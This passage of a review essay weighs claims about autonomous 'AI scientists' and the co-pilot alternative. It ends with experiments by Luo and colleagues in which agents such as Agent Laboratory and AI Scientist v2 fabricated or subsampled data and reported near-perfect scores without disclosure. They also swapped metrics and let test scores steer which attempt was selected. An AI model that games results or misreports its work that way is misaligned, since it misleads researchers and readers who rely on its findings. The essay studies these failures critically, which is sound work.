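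This is a better target, because a reader can check what a product does. It fits much of what companies were selling in 2025. But one of the three sources Channing and Ghosh cite for it, Lu and colleagues' paper on The AI Scientist, comes from none of the three companies and describes a system that spends much of its time running experiments. Channing and Ghosh also say that systems optimised for literature synthesis make errors such as data leakage and post-hoc selection (picking a version by its test score). But the study they cite, by Luo and colleagues, looked for those errors in systems that run machine-learning experiments, and a tool that only reads papers has no test data to leak.

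Channing and Ghosh conflate two complaints. Some companies present literature tools as scientists, and some systems that do run experiments run them badly. Both can be true, but they call for different remedies. Products have also moved beyond literature tools, as OpenAI's research agents and Claude Science show. Describing AI products as literature tools is still more accurate for laboratory work, since people or specialised robots do most physical experiments.

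The claim about money is harder to judge. *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?* (Buccella, 2026) discusses the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration announced in November 2025 to train AI agents on federal scientific datasets and automate research workflows. The narrative is clearly attracting public money. But agents need well-organised data, so the programme might pay for the curation that Channing and Ghosh want. A breakdown of its budget would be better evidence of this than the wording of the announcement.

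### Who gets the credit

Historians have long complained that stories about lone geniuses leave out the assistants, technicians and colleagues who made their discoveries possible, many of them women. Channing and Ghosh give the example of Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work helped to reveal the structure of DNA. They think a headline such as "AI scientist discovers X" repeats the mistake with an algorithm as the genius, leaving out the people who collected and cleaned the data, ran the confirming experiments and maintained the software. Universities and funders tend to reward work that gets credit, so fewer people will do the uncredited work, and AI will have less to learn from.

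Building scientific datasets is certainly valuable. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured protein structures, held seven structures in 1971 and now holds more than 230,000. AlphaFold's developers trained it on such structures. Channing and Ghosh estimate that data stay useful far longer than models, probably by orders of magnitude, because most models are soon replaced by slightly better ones. They do not measure this, but the archive's history makes it believable.

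These critics don't show that talk of AI scientists makes the neglect of data curators worse. By their own account, hiring and tenure committees undervalued data work because of long-standing habits. Newspapers and prize committees can also overlook curators when they credit people rather than AI. The Nobel Prize for AlphaFold went to Hassabis and Jumper, not to the curators of the Protein Data Bank. Researchers could test the claim by showing readers the same discovery under two headlines, one naming an AI scientist and the other a professor, and asking who deserves credit. The result is hard to predict. An AI scientist could even improve matters, because its trace log can list every dataset it used, which human researchers often forget to do.

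Buccella makes a related argument, that science is a social enterprise and discoveries are "never the products of a single visionary genius". She overstates it in places. She writes that AlphaFold provides no new knowledge about proteins and only makes analysing existing information more efficient, but a good prediction for a protein that nobody has measured does tell biologists something new. She also says that no empirical test could verify the double helix when researchers first proposed it, and that the idea rested on experts' reasoning. But James Watson and Francis Crick drew on X-ray measurements, including Franklin's. Buccella's account of the discovery omits Franklin, whom Channing and Ghosh use to illustrate the problem with the idea of the lone genius.

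### Searching and choosing

The revised version also adds a distinction between searching a space of possible answers and deciding what to search for. Channing and Ghosh accept that AI is excellent at the first but say it cannot yet do the second, which includes noticing results that don't fit the current theory and judging which predictions are worth testing by experiment.

OpenAI's researchers have delegated little high-level planning to their agents, which gives this some support, but the agents may be able to do more than they are given. A fairer test would have experts rank research questions from agents and scientists without knowing who proposed them, then check a few years later which questions led to useful results. Searching and choosing also overlap, since a system at the middle levels of King's scale chooses its own experiments or sub-questions. Kitano's brute-force search would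 reduce the need for good taste, but only where tests are cheap.

Channing and Ghosh borrow the sociologist Michel Callon's phrase "struggles and negotiations" for how people settle what counts as a problem. This suggests a different argument, which I think is more durable. Choosing a problem partly means persuading colleagues and funders that it matters, and deciding whose needs come first. Even if an AI proposed excellent questions, people would still have to decide which to fund. Better models would not remove that task, because it is a matter of who has a say.

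### AGI as a goal

For the word "counterproductive", Channing and Ghosh originally cited *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), which Ghosh wrote with 15 colleagues. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that pursuing AGI makes it harder for AI researchers to choose good goals. They describe six "traps", which they think already existed but get worse with talk of AGI.

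| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about the goal | Press reports that use "AGI" as if everybody agreed on its meaning |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers who describe a model's skill with images as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Choices about what is desirable pass for technical ones | Definitions of "universal intelligence" that ignore which abilities people value |
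| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives pick the goal | Chasing top scores on popular benchmarks |
| Generality debt | A "general" tool lets its makers postpone hard decisions | Papers that praise generality without defining it |
| Normalized exclusion | Other disciplines and affected people have no say | Claims that AI can replace experts, made without asking the experts |

The second trap is the most relevant to AI scientists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often confuse building something that scores well with testing a hypothesis, and exploring data with confirming a prediction. A vague goal makes this easier, because a researcher can interpret almost any result as progress towards it. Software that learned to do research from papers with these mistakes might well repeat them.

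Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals instead of one general goal, and more say for other disciplines and the people AI affects. They also consider the objection that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. King's scale of autonomy does something like this for AI scientists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule such efforts out, but argue that people want AGI as a goal because it is a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to help.

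The history that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues tell supports having many goals, since researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry bet on expert systems, the family of programs that began with DENDRAL. But it also complicates their argument, because neural networks then produced general-purpose models that proved useful in science. AI's proofs in 2026 came largely from such models, built by companies that say they are pursuing AGI. This does not show that those companies needed AGI as a goal, but it does count against the idea that the goal yields only hype. The paper is also a position paper about AI research and does not measure any effect on other sciences, so it gives little support to a claim about science as a whole.

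Hanna and Bender (2025) make a more political case in *The Myth of AGI*. They note that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. They argue that believing in AGI lets people imagine that a program good at predicting words can do science on its own or solve climate change. They call AGI claims "a cover for abandoning the current social contract", because leaders can point to a future machine instead of dealing with present needs. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats Amodei's "geniuses" as an example of the imagery AI companies use to sell themselves.

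It is fair to ask who gains from a promise, but the answer does not show whether the promise is true. The remark about predicting words is also less convincing now, since the models that produced those proofs learned partly by predicting words. Hanna and Bender have a stronger example in Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who they report said that people need not worry about AI's climate emissions because AGI will solve climate change. This is a clear case of using a future discovery as a reason to do less now, which Channing and Ghosh's complaint about waiting needed, though it concerns energy policy rather than a laboratory that stopped work.

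Expert opinion gives this case a little support. In Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Eryk Salvaggio, one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors, cites a poll conducted before March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The poll measured what AI researchers wanted to build, and someone with that preference could still expect AI scientists to succeed.

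### Whether to call a machine a scientist

Most of these arguments weaken as AI improves. One that does not comes from Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, who reject the word "scientist" for any current AI, however good its results. Their argument goes like this:

1. Science is a social activity, and scientists share a commitment to values such as honesty, openness and rigour.
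2. Scientists can trust one another because they understand these values as obligations and can choose to act on them. A being that can do this is a moral agent.
3. Current AI systems are not moral agents, because there is too little evidence that they have what moral agency requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness and emotions like guilt.
4. So they cannot be trustworthy members of a scientific community, and people should not call them scientists or list them as authors.

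They illustrate the difference with a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but we blame the parent who should have been watching. In the same way, an agent can cause a false result to appear in a journal, but the researcher who used it must answer for the mistake.

Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that the third step is controversial. Some philosophers have less demanding criteria for moral agency, and AI might one day meet stricter ones. Resnik and colleagues reply that we should treat AI as it is now, just as we don't give eight-year-olds the vote on the grounds that they will grow up. The last step depends on what "scientist" means. For Resnik and colleagues it means a member of a community with duties. King defines it by the work a machine does, and nobody who called Adam a robot scientist thought it could answer to a misconduct inquiry. Much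 of the disagreement about the word would disappear if both sides said which meaning they had in mind.

The disagreement about responsibility would remain. Resnik and colleagues would hold the human researcher responsible if an agent fabricates data, which is stricter than the usual treatment of a professor whose student does the same. They argue that otherwise nobody would be responsible. Under their rule, when an agent has done nearly all the work and no person has done enough to count as an author, they would have people contribute more from the start or add something useful afterwards, such as an audit of the data. An audit is worth having anyway, but it is strange to give people work so that a paper can have an author.

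Levy (2024) had already made the best objection in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. Levy agrees that AI cannot answer for a paper, but points out that many human authors can't either. In a large medical study, one person may analyse the data without much grasp of the hypothesis, while another runs a single clinic. Often nobody understands the whole well enough to vouch for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires each author to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and Levy thinks a great many listed authors don't meet that requirement.

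Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a requirement for authorship, in which case some AI systems may already deserve to be authors. They could enforce the requirement strictly, which would exclude AI along with many people. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would keep nearly all human authors and still exclude AI.

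Strict enforcement would exclude many of the technicians and data specialists whose work Channing and Ghosh want recognised, because these people often know one part of a study thoroughly and the rest hardly at all. Levy's third option avoids this by letting a curator be an author by answering for the dataset. It would also require a researcher who used an AI agent to answer for whatever the agent did.

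## The case for AI as a co-pilot

Levy's third option requires researchers to answer for whatever their agents do, so they have to know enough about the work to judge it. People who hold the middle position want research organised so that researchers can do this. They think AI is already useful to scientists, and that people should keep choosing the problems, running or overseeing the experiments and interpreting the results.

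Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, make the fullest case for AI as a co-pilot. They call the useful kind of AI a "co-scientist", which performs one or more research tasks while people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the physical experiments or interpreting the results. This definition is so broad that an AI that picked the question and drew the conclusions would still be a co-scientist if a technician did the pipetting. Most of their arguments, though, concern choosing the problem and judging the results, the two jobs that people keep when AI is a co-pilot.

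Bisht and colleagues limit their claim to the natural sciences and do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, which looks wise after this year's proofs. In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepts a result or reports the error within seconds. For a new material, the standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a rough sign of whether the material is stable, and making a sample can take months. Bisht and colleagues do not rule out AI scientists, but they say developers would have to change how they train and test the models, because bigger models and better scaffolds will not be enough.

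### The battery example

Bisht and colleagues illustrate their argument with the search for a solid electrolyte. In a lithium battery, ions travel between the electrodes through an electrolyte, which today is usually a flammable liquid. A good solid electrolyte must let ions through easily, remain stable in contact with the electrodes and be practical to manufacture.

Somebody has to decide which of these requirements is holding the field back. MatterGen, a model that generates inorganic materials, targets whatever property its user specifies. Conductivity is an attractive target because simulations can estimate it, while recyclability is harder to score. Bisht and colleagues call this preference for measurable goals the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary who relied heavily on statistics in the Vietnam War. People measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest and end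 up assuming it does not matter. They argue that AI makes this worse because it needs numerical goals and plenty of data.

This is a reason not to let an AI choose problems, but it does not show that people will choose well. Bisht and colleagues themselves say that AI tools distort the judgement of the scientists who use them. A chemist with a fast conductivity simulator and no easy way to test manufacturability may well choose to work on conductivity too.

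Language models also learn chemistry mostly from published papers, which leave out much of what chemists know from laboratory work. Experienced chemists know which recipes for garnet-type electrolytes, a family of ceramics, tend to produce unwanted by-products, and which high conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample. Several groups may have tried a material and given up without publishing the failure, and making a model larger would not supply that missing information.

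Records of failed experiments help when they exist. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and others, who trained a model on failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model then picked conditions for making new ones more successfully than experienced chemists did. They also cite a 2025 study by Toniato and others, in which a model for predicting chemical reactions had only 22 successful examples of the relevant type. Training on those alone raised its accuracy from 52.9% to 54.9%, and adding 748 artificial failures raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, training on the successes alone worked better than adding failures. The problem is therefore largely a lack of data, and laboratories could supply some of it by logging every failed attempt.

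Bisht and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that a model trained on the literature will tend to dismiss findings that contradict it. Their example is Daniel Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a crystal pattern that the textbooks ruled out and won a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. But human crystallographers who had learned from the same textbooks were hostile to Shechtman's finding for years.

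Tests of scientific AI seldom reveal these weaknesses. Many score a single prediction as right or wrong, whereas an electrolyte project runs for months and its goals change. If a simulation predicts high conductivity but the real sample conducts badly, a chemist would ask whether the boundaries between the sample's grains are blocking the ions, or whether the simulation left something out. A system whose fixed goal is agreement between simulation and experiment might drop the material without learning anything about its simulation.

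Bisht and colleagues go too far when they write that current agents have "no mechanism" for feeding physical results back into the models behind their predictions, since Robin, the biomedical system, already feeds such results back into its hypotheses. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how researchers ran experiments on eye cells and then used Robin to find the next step. Robin recommended measuring which genes were active in the treated cells, and later proposed two more drug candidates. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) more fairly describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal".

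### The hypothesis hivemind

The remaining obstacle Bisht and colleagues describe comes from how companies finish training their models. After a model has learned from text, people compare its answers, and the company adjusts it to give more of the kind those people prefer. Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that this makes a model's answers less varied. A chemist who asks for new electrolytes may therefore get mostly suggestions from LLZO and NASICON, two families that already dominate the literature.

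They tested whether different models at least differ from one another, using 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 102 papers, 50 from a workshop on AI for materials and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*, and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond each paper, ten separate times. For comparison, the models also did a task with a right answer, working out a paper's hypothesis from a summary of its experiments. The two tasks produced 24,480 hypotheses.

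To compare them, the researchers used a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They treated each list as an arrow in space and measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

They also used the Vendi score to estimate how many different ideas a set of hypotheses contains. For n hypotheses, the calculation starts from the n-by-n table of their similarities and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of the resulting table, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ). If ten hypotheses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If all ten are entirely unrelated, each eigenvalue is 0.1 and the score is 10.

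| New hypotheses compared | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model and same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, models from different companies, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Similarity, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers about ten papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

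Asking ten models instead of one adds only about a fifth to a quarter more variety. A laboratory that consults several AI systems for independent opinions will get less independence than it expects, as will a journal that appoints several AI reviewers.

The experiment does not show that people would do better, because Bisht and colleagues did not ask any scientists to extend the same papers. Their prompt also asked for one sentence about a gap that the paper itself identified, which leaves little room for surprise. Each request was separate, so a model could not avoid repeating itself, as it might if asked for ten different ideas at once. The experiment also did not test the models as they were before preference training, so it cannot show that this training caused the similarity. Bisht and colleagues say only that their result is consistent with that explanation.

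### What would have to change

Bisht and colleagues do want autonomous AI scientists eventually, because expert judgement is scarce and career incentives discourage people from long, risky projects. They propose several changes to get there:

- Train models against scientific simulators, which check an answer much faster than a laboratory can.
- Give each agent a lasting record of what it believes, such as a network of hypotheses with a probability for each, and update it after every result.
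- Require AI systems to register each hypothesis publicly before they test it.
- Collect what papers leave out, including failed experiments and annotated videos of laboratory work.
- Adjust the last stage of training so that a model reflects the full range of expert opinion.
- Use public reviews of papers and grant proposals to teach models which problems are worth pursuing.

Registration looks like the most useful option for the effort involved. An agent can do it automatically, and the register would show how many hypotheses failed before one succeeded, which post-hoc selection hides. It would also create the missing record of failures. Training against simulators fits the battery example less well, because the simulation itself may be wrong and the model could learn its mistakes along with its physics.

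If these remedies work, much of the case for keeping people in charge will no longer hold. Bisht and colleagues accept this, so their argument covers current systems and the next few generations.

### What a co-pilot does

Google's co-scientist is the best-known system promoted this way. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) introduced it as a "virtual scientific collaborator". A researcher sets a goal, and several agents built on Google's Gemini model propose, criticise, compare and refine hypotheses while a supervising agent coordinates the work. The agents can search the web and specialist databases, and use tools such as AlphaFold. Researchers then decide which proposals to test.

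Google's Co-Scientist rates its hypotheses with Elo, the method that ranks chess players by who beats whom. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that experts' own best guesses on 15 research goals earned higher ratings after the system revised them. This is weak evidence because the ratings come from the system's own automatic evaluation. On 11 of those goals, experts preferred its proposals to those of other AI models and rated them higher for novelty and impact. That comparison does not show how much a scientist gains from using the system. Some of its drug proposals have since shown activity in laboratory cells.

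Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), a system for machine-learning research, gives people more chances to intervene. It starts from a person's idea, then reviews the literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a report. It can do all of this autonomously, but in co-pilot mode it stops after each subtask, and a researcher either lets it continue or sends it back with notes, for instance to include a paper it missed.

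Newer systems concentrate human effort at fewer points. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists choose among hypotheses, agents do the implementation, and separate audit agents help people follow what happened. *HLER* (2026) describes a system for economics with human "decision gates", where researchers pick hypotheses, evaluate intermediate results and decide whether a draft is worth pursuing.

Many scientists use AI for more limited tasks. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) was written mostly by hand. The team used agents mainly to search the literature, and found them most useful there. The agents sometimes got authors' names wrong or gave one-sided accounts of a paper, but these mistakes did little harm because the researchers read every work they cited themselves.

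### Whether people improve the results

Schmidgall and colleagues tested their system in both autonomous and co-pilot modes. It first wrote 15 papers autonomously, and ten PhD students reviewed three each. Researchers then used co-pilot mode to produce one paper on a set topic and one on a topic of their own, and outside reviewers scored the results.

| Measure | Autonomous | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
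| Overall score from reviewers (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.9 | 2.38 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.13 |

Human involvement made the papers sounder but no more important, and their average score was still well below the 5.85 average for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024. Schmidgall and colleagues call the overall improvement significant but report no statistical test. The co-pilot scores for each type of topic are all multiples of a quarter point, which is consistent with only four researchers taking part.

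The researchers who steered the system were also less satisfied with it than the students who only read its output. They rated the experiments 2.38 out of 5, while the students gave 3.2 to those in autonomous papers by the same underlying model. The researchers blamed the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind. Perhaps they noticed more of what was missing because they knew what they had wanted.

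The study more strongly supports leaving the judging to people. An automated reviewer gave the autonomous papers 6.1 out of 10, which would put them above the average accepted paper, while human reviewers gave them 3.8.

Bisht and colleagues base their claim that quality falls under full automation on a different source, which they call a "controlled study" but which is a report on a conference. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) says the conference required an AI as first author and asked people to state how much of each stage the AI had done. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. That is about seven acceptances from 59 papers, or 12%, compared with roughly 21% for the rest.

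The direction of the gap fits the co-pilot position, but with so few papers the gap could be due to chance. Researchers were also not assigned to use more or less AI, and those with better ideas may simply have contributed more. Taken together, papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage made up almost equal shares of submissions (56.7%) and acceptances (55.3%).

Older research on other kinds of work suggests when a person is likely to help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

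People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

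Most of these experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of answers, which is very different from running a research project. Still, the pattern supports human control over problem choice and interpretation as long as people are better at them, and suggests that the same control could become a handicap once they are not. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between person and machine in advance, which is how most co-pilots are meant to work. Those experiments showed a gain, but it was not statistically significant.

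The newest evidence comes from *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), which compared 70 one-page research proposals from 35 student teams, some working with AI and others only with people. Human reviewers scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. A week of revision raised scores more, by 0.18 points across both groups. The two groups worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between the questions may hide a real effect of AI.

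The tie may also understate how much AI helped, because the AI-assisted teams seem to have been smaller. The questionnaires list 19 people in the 18 AI-assisted teams and 31 in the 17 all-human teams. If those numbers are roughly complete, one student with AI did about as well as two students together. When Chen and colleagues had the model GPT-4.1 score the proposals, it scored the AI-assisted ones 0.18 points higher. The human reviewers found no such advantage.

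*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) reports that an AI working with a human scientist improved a commercial search-ranking system by 0.083%, on top of a 0.118% gain from changes that people had designed. This result measures how much AI added to human work, but the dispute over autonomy is more about how much human involvement improves research done by AI.

### Objections to the middle position

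Every description of a co-pilot divides the work between person and machine, but the division keeps changing. In early 2025, Agent Laboratory relied on people for its ideas. By August 2026, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) described the remaining human role as increasingly "verification, steering, and diversity injection rather than generation".

Bisht and colleagues reply that the human role will shrink only where someone solves the problems they describe, and that more capability of the current kind will not solve them. This answer can at least be tested, because they have published the code for the hivemind experiment and anyone can run it on newer models. If larger models trained in the same way give much more varied answers, Bisht and colleagues were wrong about that obstacle.

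Oversight can also become a formality. A busy researcher can approve everything at Agent Laboratory's checkpoints. In its autonomous mode, DiscoveryAgent pursues its own hypotheses without asking. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people often rely on an AI's suggestions without looking further. This temptation probably grows as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

Bisht and colleagues' reply doesn't really deal with this, because they describe where human judgement is needed but not whether people will exercise it. They do address the related worry that automation will weaken the training of future scientists, and want students to keep running experiments by hand even when a model has predicted the outcome. This would help, but a laboratory in a hurry may not give students the time.

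"Co-scientist" and its synonyms are also sales terms. Google DeepMind (2026) called Co-Scientist a "dedicated partner" when it released the system to individual researchers. Google Cloud promises "novel, valid, impactful breakthroughs" in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), a sponsor's slide deck for the biotechnology industry. According to Nature Asia, the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop, yet the Robin team called its paper *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that people call such systems "AI scientists", "co-scientists" and "virtual scientific collaborators".

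The label "co-pilot" can reassure buyers just as "AI scientist" can excite investors, so the label alone doesn't show which one a system is. That depends on who chose the problem, who checked the result, and whether that person could have rejected it.

The three positions differ on whether AI agents use sound methods and reason from evidence, how much their success depends on results being quick and easy to check, and whether the discoveries attributed to them hold up. They also differ on how the "AI scientist" narrative affects science, and on whether a correct result that nobody understands is enough.

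## Experiments on four errors of method

Much of the debate about whether AI scientists use sound methods goes back to one set of experiments. Luo and colleagues devised the puzzle with rows of coloured shapes and gave it to two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist v2. They looked for four errors that make a result seem better than it is.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
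|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | A researcher tests a method on datasets where high scores come easily | Testing a shape-sorting method only on short rows with simple rules |
| Data leakage | Information from the test data reaches the training or design of the method | The same row appears in the training and test data, so the method can remember the answer |
| Metric misuse | A researcher reports a measure because it flatters the result, or replaces the measure the task called for | Calculating two measures and reporting only the higher one |
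| Post-hoc selection | A researcher tries many versions and reports the one that scored best on the test data | Testing 20 equally good versions and publishing the luckiest |

A paper can contain any of these errors even if a program really produced every number in it, so a reviewer who sees only the paper will find them hard to detect.

### Why the puzzle had to be new

Language models learn from much of the public internet, including popular benchmarks and often their answers. An AI scientist that did well on a familiar benchmark might be remembering the answers. It might also pick a benchmark because many papers use it, which an observer could mistake for a preference for easy tests. Luo and colleagues therefore generated all their data themselves.

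The puzzle uses four shapes and four colours, and a row must meet every condition in the hidden rule to be accepted. A condition may concern how many times a shape appears, the colour at a position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two shapes comes first. Because the researchers wrote the rules and made the rows, they could set the difficulty, attach wrong labels on purpose and work out the highest score that an honest method could reach.

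This control made the experiments somewhat less realistic. In a real field, researchers know which benchmarks matter and why, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about sets of meaningless symbols. A system that chooses carelessly among these sets might choose better among medical datasets.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets, each slightly harder than the one before because it had a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to pick four. They also showed each system the best previous score on each dataset, which they had set lower for the harder ones.

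The researchers ran each system 1,000 times and stopped it once it had chosen its datasets. Agent Laboratory named its datasets in 945 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A system that picked four at random would do this about once in 4,845 runs. When the researchers removed the previous scores, the figure was still 79.6%. They had shuffled the list, so the first four were a fair mixture of easy and hard datasets, and choosing them did not make the results look better. It could do so outside the experiment, where lists usually have an order, such as the most popular first.

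The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in only 350 of its 1,000 research plans. When it could see previous scores, 47.1% of the datasets it chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not. The lower figure is roughly what random choice would give, because without the scores the system could not tell easy datasets from hard ones.

Two details make this look less like cheating. The instructions required each system to justify its choice by how the benchmarks suited its "algorithm's strengths", which is close to a request for favourable ones. Easy datasets are also an odd choice for a system meant to beat the state of the art, because a previous best of 95% leaves much less room for improvement than one of 70%.

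Luo and colleagues also write that the systems avoided benchmarks on which their own methods did well. The experiment could not show this, because neither system had run any method when it chose benchmarks.

### Leakage and home-made data

Luo and colleagues gave some rows the wrong label to catch systems that trained on the test data. If a random fifth of the test labels are wrong, a method that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will match only the correct labels and score 80%. A method cannot tell from the training data which test labels are wrong, so a score well above 80% means that either the test labels leaked or the score comes from other data.

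The researchers made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, either in the validation and test data only or in the training data as well. Each system then did 20 runs without being told about the wrong labels.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% limit once, scoring 71%, and the researchers found that it had used only part of the dataset. In another run it made up its own dataset, writing in its logs that this would make prototyping faster. It did not disclose either problem in its papers. In seven of the 20 runs it scored below 54% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

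The AI Scientist v2 usually came within three points of the limit, so it had nearly worked out the rule. But in five runs it used a sample of the rows or generated new ones. It reported 100% in three of these runs and 97.48% in a fourth, where the limits were 80% or 70%. A fair sample of the original rows would also have included wrong labels, so the perfect scores almost certainly came from rows it had generated with every label right. It sometimes did not mention the substitution in its papers.

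So neither system trained on the test data. But a score of 100% on a benchmark where 80% was the limit badly misleads readers, whatever the cause. The instructions may have contributed, because they said the test labels were withheld but also asked for test accuracy, which nobody can calculate without the labels. A careful human assistant would have asked about this contradiction.

### Two equally good measures

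Researchers often have good reasons to prefer one measure to another, which makes metric misuse hard to prove. Luo and colleagues invented two measures with nothing to choose between them. Shape-weighted accuracy gives a row more weight the more different shapes it contains:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ C(i) × correct(i) / Σ C(i)

Here C(i) is the number of different shapes in row i, and correct(i) is 1 if the method labelled the row correctly and 0 if not. A row with all four shapes counts four times as much as a row with only one. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same for colours.

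The researchers then made the two measures disagree. In some runs they mislabelled 30% of the test rows that had all four shapes, which hurts the shape measure more. A simple method they tried scored 68.0% on shape and 71.5% on colour. In other runs they did the same to rows with all four colours, and the method scored 66.6% on shape and 61.6% on colour. A system that cherry-picked would report whichever measure was higher and leave out the other.

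Neither system did this consistently. In 80 runs, neither ever reported the colour measure alone, although it was the more flattering measure in half of them. Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended on which one its instructions named first. When they named shape first, it reported only shape in all 20 runs, including the ten where shape looked worse. When they named colour first, it reported both measures in 17 runs and shape alone in three.

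The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 it reported neither, and instead used the F1 score (another classification measure), the training loss or a measure it invented. The instructions allowed some freedom, since they specified measures "like" the two named ones, but they also required results on "the provided metrics". Training loss is the hardest of these substitutes to justify, because it measures how well a method fits the data it learned from, not how well it handles new rows.

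Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse. But a system that swaps the measure is still a nuisance, because nobody can compare its result with earlier work.

### Picking the winner by its test score

Post-hoc selection can inflate results without bad intent or faulty code. Suppose an agent builds five methods, each correct 80% of the time in the long run, and tests them on the same 1,000 rows. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.3 points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126. If the methods make their mistakes independently, the best of the five scores will on average be 1.16 times that amount above 80%, or close to 81.5%. An agent that reports only this score claims an improvement of about 1.5 points that does not exist.

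With 100 methods, the best score would average about 83%, and an agent can build 100 methods far more easily than a student can. A bigger test set reduces the problem. On 10,000 rows, the best of five methods would average about 80.5%.

Luo and colleagues found that neither system saved the test data for one final measurement, since the step that picks the best attempt could see the test scores. To find out whether the scores affected the choice, they did the following:

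1. They had each system carry out 20 projects. From each project they took five attempts whose training, validation and test scores all put them in the same order.
2. They asked the system's own selection step to pick the best of the five, ten times for each project.
3. They reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and asked again.

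If the selection step ignored the test scores, its choices would not change.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
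| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

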